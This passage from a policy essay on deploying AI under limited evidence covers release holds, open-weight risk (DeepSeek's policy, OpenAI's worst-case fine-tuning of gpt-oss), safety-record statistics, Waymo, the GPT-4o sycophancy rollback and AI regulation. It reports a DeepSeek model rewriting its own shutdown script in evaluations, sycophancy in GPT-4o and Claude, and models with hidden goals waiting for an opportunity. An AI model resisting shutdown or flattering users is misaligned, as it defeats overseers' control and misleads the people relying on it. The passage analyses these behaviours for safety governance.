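"Improve" could mean almost anything, so Anthropic needs to specify what evidence would end the pause. A reasonable condition would be that independent teams that had each beaten an earlier version of the filters fail to get dangerous help past the new ones in a fixed period. Anthropic could also cap the share of innocent requests that the filters may block, since otherwise it could meet the first condition by refusing everything to do with biology. It would also have to run the tests with the model it wants to release, because a stronger model may give useful help in answers that look harmless.

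The usual criticism of such holds is that outsiders can't verify them. They can see that a model isn't on sale, but they can't see the test results, how close the company was to releasing it, or how much its own staff use it during the hold. When the company ends the hold, they also can't check whether the evidence has changed. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, writes more generally that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will strictly carry out safety promises they wrote themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

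This criticism is fair, but a hold at least visibly keeps the public from using the model, while a promise about internal use has no visible effect. A developer could answer much of the criticism by giving an outside reviewer the release condition in advance, then letting that reviewer announce whether the model met it. The details of the filters could stay secret.

### Open weights

A developer can respond to a mistake at every level of access except published weights. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, the company could comply because the models ran on servers it controlled. A developer can't comply with such an order once it has published a model's weights.

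A downloaded model also loses its safeguards. The filters on a company's servers don't come with it, and anyone with the right skills can train away its refusals. In an evaluation by the research organisation Concordia AI, described in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them. Testing only the online service would have underestimated the rate for a downloaded copy by a factor of more than three.

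For open weights, the developer's claim therefore has to cover the model as published and every version that others could reasonably make from it. They may train it on dangerous material, attach better software or combine it with other models. In rough terms, the developer has to show that

danger measured today + later gains from modification < acceptable limit

The second term is the hard one. Better supporting software alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate in a security test from 5% to 71%, which would have exceeded even a limit of 50%. The developer can't set an end date for the claim either, because copies of the model remain. Later gains matter less once much stronger models are freely available, but the developer doesn't control when that happens.

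#### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried to measure part of the second term in 2025, before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To simulate an attacker, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on contest puzzles in which players break into practice systems.

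The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. Gpt-oss may have slightly raised the biology ability available from open models, but it didn't raise it substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because the researchers made some of the changes an attacker would make and had more skill and computing power than most attackers. But the study couldn't cover training methods that didn't exist in 2025, and it tested only two kinds of harm. It supports the claim that a strong team couldn't make the model very dangerous that year. To claim more than that, OpenAI had to judge how much better attackers would get.

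#### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The company has mostly released its models as open weights and intends to continue. According to the policy, which Exame (2026) quotes in Portuguese, the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and under what conditions. Publishing a model's weights requires a separate decision from approving it for the website or API access.

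DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with average scores overall may still be the most dangerous in one area. The comparison puts the model in one of three levels:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
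|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The model passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | DeepSeek analyses how close the model is to its "red lines" (unacceptable levels of risk), reduces the risks and considers a phased release, and its ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The analysis also shows a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines, and DeepSeek documents it |

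Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without its online service's filters. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can suspend the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The policy puts the burden of proof on the developer where the stakes are highest. If the analysis of an L3 model is inconclusive, the weights stay private, but the online service may still go ahead. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) likewise reports that DeepSeek can't publish weights at this level without documented evidence of the margin.

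The levels are less reliable because both reference points move. Suppose experts could score hacking ability from 0 to 100, with the best open model at 50 and the best closed one at 70. A DeepSeek model at 60 is L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If another company then releases an open model that scores 65, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and goes through the standard procedure, although it can do as much damage as before. This is the moving baseline problem again, since each company's release can justify the next.

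Testing without filters also covers only part of what an attacker would do, because it leaves in place whatever caution the model learned in training. DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This distinction is useful for an online service but less reassuring for open weights, because whoever downloads the model can change its tendencies. DeepSeek would need something like OpenAI's worst-case training to find out how dangerous a determined user could make the model.

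DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits. Its ethics committee must have at least seven members, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists their departments, which include management, safety, law, and the model and product teams. Outside experts may join when necessary. The company requires its safety testers to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases, but some of the people who vote on a release will have helped to build the model.

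Outsiders will see little of DeepSeek's reasoning about what to release. DeepSeek plans to state in each model card which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish, but *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Some secrecy may be justified, as with Anthropic's redactions, but a developer that publishes weights can't reverse the decision, so it has more reason than usual to let an independent reviewer read the analysis before release.

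### What restriction costs

Restricting a model that can find software flaws leaves some of those flaws unfixed. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. About 200 organisations then had access to Mythos Preview, or at most one for every thousand in that estimate. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be easier to attack than Apple, and is less likely to have access.

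However, wider access wouldn't have helped in proportion. Anthropic found that the model could find flaws faster than people could check, report and repair them, so giving it to another thousand organisations might mostly have added to the backlog. Restrictions probably do more harm in work that has no such backlog, such as biology research that a filter blocks by mistake.

Vetting also favours organisations that are already large and well connected. Several of the first partners sell security products, and months of early access to the best model may help them against smaller competitors. A developer can reduce this advantage by publishing its criteria and letting anyone apply, as a verification programme does, but can't remove it entirely because meeting strict security requirements costs money. People in countries where the developer doesn't operate may not be able to apply at all.

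Open weights avoid most of these problems. People can run the model cheaply on their own computers, keep sensitive data to themselves and adapt it without asking anyone. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* that they can also use it for cyberattacks, and that cheap, customisable Chinese models now compete with the closed American ones. A clinic that can't send patient records to a foreign company may have to use an open model or none. If DeepSeek withholds its best weights, that clinic will have to use an older or weaker model.

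The benefits of a restriction are also temporary. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Keeping such a model from the public gives defenders about that long to repair their systems, which may prevent a great deal of damage if they use the time well. Otherwise, honest users will have gone without the model for up to a year, and attackers will still be able to exploit the same flaws.

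Outside research is harder at every level of access short of open weights. Researchers who can't use a model can't check its developer's test results, and those who can use it only through a filter can't tell what the filter hides. DeepSeek says it publishes weights partly so that outsiders can inspect its models and build new safety tools. A closed developer can get some of the same benefit by giving independent researchers the same terms as vetted partners and letting them publish what they find. But it would still choose the researchers, and it might exclude those most likely to find fault.

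## Widening or withdrawing access as use accumulates

When a developer gives a few people access to a model, it starts to collect evidence that tests can't provide, because real users are applying the model to real problems. If nothing goes wrong, the developer has a reason to give more people access. Developers can also justify wider access by adding safeguards, as Anthropic did between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. More often they cite a record of safe use, though such a record usually proves less than people expect.

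### How far a clean record reaches

Littlewood and Strigini's result, that a system with a clean record has about an even chance of doubling it, also follows from a simple model. Suppose the medical assistant has completed *n* conversations without a seriously harmful reply, and that every failure rate *p* from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before it started, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance that the next *m* conversations are clean as well is

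∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 60,000 clean conversations, the next 6,000 have a 91% chance of being clean. A developer that wants 95% can allow only about 3,200 more.

Taking small steps doesn't make an eventual failure less likely. If the developer increases the total by 10% at a time, it needs 78 steps to get from 60,000 conversations to 100 million. Each step has a 91% chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that all of them do is about 0.06%, the same as for a single large step. Small steps do let the developer stop early. An assistant that fails once in 20,000 conversations would give about 5,000 harmful replies in the single large step. With small steps, it would on average have given one by the end of the third.

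The weak point of this model is its prior, which treats a failure rate of 90% as being as plausible as one of 0.001%. Nobody would let patients use an assistant they thought might fail 90% of the time. Another standard prior for someone with no opinion gives more weight to very low and very high rates. With the same data, it raises the chance of doubling the record without a failure from 50% to 71%.

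Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, avoid most of this problem by asking for only one prior number. This is *P*, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all and so will never fail. They assume nothing about how often a faulty system fails, and use whichever failure rate *q* makes the future look worst. The chance that the next *m* uses are clean is then at least the lowest value, over all *q*, of

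[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The next step is riskiest if the system has an intermediate failure rate, because a system that fails often would have failed already and one that almost never fails will probably get through the next step too. Suppose *P*, the probability before any use that the system is fault-free, is 82%, and the next step involves as much use as the whole past record. In the worst case, a faulty system would have had roughly an even chance of getting this far, and the next step still has a 95% chance of passing without a failure.

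| Size of the next step, compared with past clean use | Chance it is clean, with a uniform prior | *P* needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five times | 17% | 92% |
| Equal | 50% | 82% |
| One half | 67% | 72% |
| One fifth | 83% | 50% |
| One twenty-fifth | 96% | 7% |

The record provides nearly all of the developer's confidence for the smallest step, but it adds very little for the largest, because the developer must already have been 92% confident at the start.

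Reviewers would find it hard to defend even a 7% chance that a language model has no dangerous fault. The method still works approximately if *P* is the probability that the failure rate is too low to matter over the step being considered. For example, reviewers might be 50% confident that the assistant and its separate safety mechanisms together let through fewer than one seriously harmful reply in 10 million conversations. After 60,000 clean conversations, they could allow another 12,000. Once use reaches the millions, a rate of 1 in 10 million is no longer negligible, and the reviewers need new evidence that the rate is lower.

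The method assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that failures are independent, and that past uses are typical of future ones. Bishop and colleagues warn, for instance, against using a summer's driving to predict the winter. The method also assumes that there have been no failures, and a single one removes all the confidence it provided. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, because a car that is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres shouldn't have one in the first 100,000. Later, even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents, and its operator needs ordinary statistics on how often they happen.

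The permitted step is an amount of use, not a length of time. Bishop and colleagues show that if a record supports five times as much future use as it contains, one clean year justifies five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half for one that grows by the same number of cars each month. Popular software can grow much faster than that. If use doubles every month, the same record never covers more than the next 2.6 months, however long the product has been in service. If the record supports only one fifth as much future use as it contains, it covers about eight days.

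Aviation has long worked in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests can't justify confidence in an aircraft type's entire life, but may justify confidence in a small fleet's first six months. The record from those months then helps to justify the next six.

Operation can also correct a mistaken safety case. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of a system that engineers claim fails once in 10 million missions. If there is a 10% chance that their argument is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 100, the overall chance of failure on the first mission is about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of that risk comes from doubt about the argument, and the doubt shrinks quickly as missions succeed, because a system that fails once in 100 missions is unlikely to complete 1,000 without a failure. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable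 Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how wrong an assessment before operation can be.

### Driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety before going on sale. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and called for regulations that could change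 as the technology did.

Strong prior evidence helps, but less than one might hope. Bishop and colleagues report that someone already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target would still need 69 million miles without a death.

According to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer in California must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. Under the rules the state approved in April 2026, each testing phase takes 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Even if nobody is hurt in 50,000 miles, the true injury rate could be nearly 80 times that of human drivers. The mileage requirement can therefore reveal only very dangerous vehicles, and most of the assurance has to come from other sources. Covington's *California's new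 AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules also impose stricter requirements for safety cases and reporting.

California can also return a company to an earlier permit stage. In 2023 it suspended permits held by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

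#### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest record. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. At the human crash rate Waymo uses today, people driving the same distance would have had about 12 serious crashes, so an 85% reduction means Waymo had about two. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 98%.

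By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. The 95% interval for the reduction is now roughly 85% to 99%, if one treats the human figure as exact. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%.

The human baseline comes from police reports and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. The company adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It doesn't correct for underreporting of serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. Waymo's own researchers make the comparison, but they use public crash reports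 and publish the data for others to check.

Waymo has driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it did so while carrying passengers rather than in testing before release. It says it still has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The comparison also combines many software versions and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

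#### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating cars without a human driver on the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company had paused freeway rides and made corrections after similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which puts it back at the first stage for this kind of road.

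The state restricted Waymo's cars after incidents that injured nobody, even though the cars had an excellent safety record. That record covers only surface streets, where Waymo may still operate, so it provides almost no evidence about closed freeway lanes. Waiting for an injury would have meant waiting until a car hit a construction worker. Three cars made the same mistake, which also suggests a fault in the shared software, so any of the company's cars might repeat the mistake.

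The ban also shows how hard it is to choose what to count. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. A rule based on the number of accidents would have penalized Waymo for growing, but one based only on the crash rate would have missed the problems in construction zones.

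Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. A developer that restores access as soon as it issues a fix is therefore relying on that fix before anyone has evidence that it works.

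### When the record stops applying

Updates are the most common problem, because a clean record is direct evidence only about the version that produced it. If the new version is probably no worse, giving the old record partial credit makes more sense than discarding it or counting it in full. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much credit it deserves. In their example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

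The car in that example stayed the same, and the paper leaves changes to the system for later work. An update to a language model is harder to judge than a change of season, because retraining can alter the model's behaviour on subjects the developer didn't intend to change. For the medical assistant, it would be safer not to count the old version's record until the new version has passed the same tests and completed some supervised use.

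New users and tasks can make the record out of date even when the model stays the same. Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic (too eager to please) when people asked it for personal guidance. According to the passage Willison quotes, two subjects stood out, with sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. If more people start asking a model about their relationships, its overall rate of sycophancy will rise without any update.

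The developer also has to find out about the failures. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a television station's video prompted the investigation, and that a school district in Austin documented 19 violations. NHTSA thought earlier violations were very likely. A chatbot's failures are harder to discover, because nobody films a patient who has a heart attack and stays at home on its advice. If the developer hears about only one in ten harmful replies, 100,000 conversations without a report are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 3,300, rather than the 1 in 33,000 that would apply if it heard about all of them.

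Failure reports can also mislead assessors when they omit the type of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider logs that record each failure of a car's safety monitor, but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. They find that even assessors who try to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log of complaints about the medical assistant would have the same defect if it didn't separate missed emergencies from unnecessary trips to hospital.

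A clean record is almost no evidence that a model won't cause a rare disaster. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, it has a 99.5% chance of going five years without one, so five years without a catastrophe hardly distinguish it from a model with no such risk. A model with hidden goals might also behave well until it had a good opportunity to act on them. A developer therefore shouldn't widen access to dangerous biological knowledge just because nobody has made a weapon yet. It can still learn from near misses, such as serious attempts at misuse that its filters blocked or forbidden actions that its monitors caught.

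### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release and how it weighed that evidence.

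The update combined several changes, one of which trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

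The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

A larger user trial would probably not have helped. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people like, and the trial then measured whether people liked them. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have measured the same thing more precisely. The testers' unease was valuable because they were judging the model in another way.

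No company can cancel a release whenever a tester has a vague bad feeling, because with enough testers somebody always will. But OpenAI could have paused for a few days and written about a hundred prompts in which the user is mistaken, furious or about to do something rash. If the model had encouraged even a tenth of these users, the test would have exposed the problem. OpenAI could also have limited the update to 1% of users for a week. That would have been about five million people, more than enough to reveal a fault that was obvious two days after the full release.

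OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. Flattery does more damage in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet, and OpenAI acknowledged that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

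### Writing the triggers in advance

A developer can make decisions about access less dependent on the mood before a launch by setting *triggers* in advance, which are conditions under which it will expand access, keep it unchanged or withdraw it. Each trigger needs something to count, an amount of use over which to count it, and a person who must act, all of which are missing from a commitment such as "We will monitor closely."

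For the medical assistant, the triggers could look like this:

| Stage | Expand when | Hold when | Withdraw when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse reads every reply before the patient does | 67,000 conversations in a row contain no seriously harmful draft, and nurses catch at least 90% of planted ones | A seriously harmful draft appears | A seriously harmful reply gets past a nurse |
| A few clinics, 20,000 conversations a year | Clinicians review a full year of conversations and find no seriously harmful reply, and the safety mechanisms stop 300 out of 300 dangerous test cases | One seriously harmful reply reaches a patient, or more than 5% of conversations concern subjects the tests left out | A second one reaches a patient within 12 months |
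| The public, up to 1 million conversations a year | Outside reviewers accept a new safety case | The safety mechanisms intervene twice as often as they did in the clinics | The same fault harms two patients |

Holding means admitting no new users and making no other changes until someone has found the cause. Withdrawing means going back at least one stage, or stopping the deployment if it is at the first stage. A change to the underlying model triggers a hold at every stage.

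The 67,000 conversations in the first row are the 60,000 that a deployment of 20,000 requires, plus an allowance for nurses missing a tenth of harmful drafts. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take two nurses about a year. That is expensive, but it provides better evidence than the original test because the questions come from real patients and the assistant has much less reason to behave as if it were being tested.

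A withdrawal trigger can be too sensitive or not sensitive enough. If the clinics tolerate an average of one seriously harmful reply a year, chance alone will produce some bad years:

| Harmful replies in a year that trigger withdrawal | Chance of withdrawing an assistant exactly at the limit | Chance of withdrawing one five times over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
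| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 74% |

Holding access steady after the first harmful reply and withdrawing it after the second is a reasonable compromise. The developer would sometimes withdraw an acceptable assistant, but it would miss only 4% of those that are five times too dangerous. These figures assume that clinicians find every harmful reply, which they can attempt only while the service is small.

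A million conversations are too many for clinicians to read. If 50 replies a year were seriously harmful and clinicians read a random 1% of conversations, they would find about one harmful reply every two years. The developer would have to search where harm is most likely, for example by phoning patients who mentioned chest pain and asking local hospitals about patients who had used the service. It should also watch for smaller, more frequent problems. If the assistant's doses suddenly have to be corrected against the table of checked doses twice as often, the developer can act before anyone is hurt.

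The clinics' record alone would take about 14 years to justify a public service handling a million conversations a year. If reviewers tolerate one harm a year, each year's use can be a third of all the clean conversations so far, so the total grows by a third annually. If the separate safety mechanisms stop 99% of seriously harmful replies, the original 60,000 clean conversations are enough for up to 2 million a year. The developer can therefore expand much faster by proving that its mechanisms work than by waiting for a longer record. It could also ask its reviewers to tolerate more than one harm a year, but it would have to make that request explicit.

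The rules should also say who may act on a trigger. Any nurse, clinician or tester should be able to start a hold, including for a reason no test covers. The developer should have to answer that person in writing before lifting the hold. Someone outside the company should have to approve any expansion. If the review isn't finished by the planned date, access should stay at its current level.

The developer should also prepare for withdrawal by keeping the previous version ready and practising the switch, since even OpenAI needed a day to switch back. It must not let the telephone advice line close as soon as the assistant seems to work, or patients will have nowhere else to get advice when the assistant is withdrawn.

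Waymo's experience with school buses and construction zones is a good reason not to let a developer repair a fault after a withdrawal and carry on from where it stopped. Suppose the assistant told two patients with unusual heart symptoms to rest at home. Someone who didn't work on the repair should write 300 new cases of that kind, and the repaired assistant should handle all of them safely before it goes back to the nurses. The nurses would then start counting from zero.

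## What regulators can require and verify

The developer of the medical assistant follows its triggers voluntarily and could drop them. A law could require it to follow them, as long as a regulator can tell whether it has complied. An *outcome rule* sets a result that the system must achieve, a *process rule* sets steps that the company must take, and a *disclosure rule* sets what the company must publish or report.

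| Kind of rule | Example for the medical assistant | What a regulator can truthfully say if the developer complies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fewer than 1 in 20,000 conversations may contain a seriously harmful reply | "In conversations like those tested, the failure rate is below the limit, with 95% confidence" |
| Process | The developer must run 60,000 test conversations and have clinicians check the grades | "The developer ran the tests, and clinicians checked them" |
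| Disclosure | The developer must publish its results and report serious injuries | "Anyone can read what the developer reported" |

Only the first statement is about the assistant. A developer can run every required test on the wrong questions, or publish an accurate account of a dangerous product, and still comply with the other two rules.

Outcome rules are nevertheless rare for frontier AI, because a regulator has to be able to prove that a company broke them. If the limit were one harmful reply in a year of 100 million conversations, checking it would take about 300 million tests without a harmful reply. For a danger such as help with a biological weapon, there is no rate to check. Lawmakers can instead define the outcome in words, for example by banning "unreasonable risk", but a court would then have to decide a question that testing couldn't settle. New York's legislature tried this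 in June 2025 with its first version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and kept the duties to plan, report and publish.

Anthropic preferred disclosure for a similar reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important dangers.

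### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include chemical and biological attacks, large-scale hacking, manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

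Before release, a signatory defines levels of risk for each danger, mostly by what a model can do. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. The signatory explains how it uses these levels to decide which risks are acceptable. It may go ahead only if the risks are still acceptable after it has allowed for a safety margin. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

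Suppose a company scores hacking ability from 0 to 100 and considers anything above 60 unacceptable. Its model scores 50. If the testers may have missed 5 points of ability, and better supporting software could add 8 more after the assessment, the model could reach 63 and the company shouldn't release it as it is. The code lists both uncertainties, along with the chance that attackers get round the safeguards, but gives no method for quantifying them. A company that allowed only 3 points for all of them would get 53 and release the model. Even so, the margin means that uncertainty counts against release, which is about as close as an official text comes to evidence-bounded deployment.

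The code also sets standards for the tests. A company has to make sure its results are accurate in the test setting, for example by using large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data. It also has to show that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, for example by recording how the test differs from real use. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report with the results, its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

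The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like, but not to check the grading. If the grader were wrong about 1% of answers, a set of five would include a mistake only 5% of the time. Independent evaluators also get free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The company can't normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

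The company itself defines what is "acceptable", because it chooses the levels, the margin and the form of its risk estimate, which may be a single word such as "moderate". If the company complies, the AI Office can truthfully say that the company reasoned carefully and kept to its own conclusion. The office has begun to limit this freedom. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German article from August 2026, it accepts clauses based on marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

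The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can test a model itself. This power may matter more than anything in the code, because it gives the regulator evidence that the company didn't select.

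### High-risk rules without standards

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, whose failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples are software that sorts job applications or assists in surgery. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The EU has postponed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

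The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that this made compliance harder than expected. If a company makes a program that sorts job applications, it can't easily achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" until someone specifies how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. The EU delayed a rule because the means of checking it weren't ready, which is a clear example of measurement-bounded governance. Meanwhile the systems stay in use. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the new duties generally apply only if it later changes the design significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

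The new dates don't depend on the standards, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's requirements for high-risk systems were too demanding from the start and that the delay only postpones the problem.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from their internal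 use of models. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk for a model. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. The state can therefore establish that a company did what it promised, regardless of how much it promised. This gives some legal force to previously voluntary policies, but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

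New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, in its final form, closely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The federal government opposes many state AI laws. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those it considers onerous.

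### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee will oversee both.

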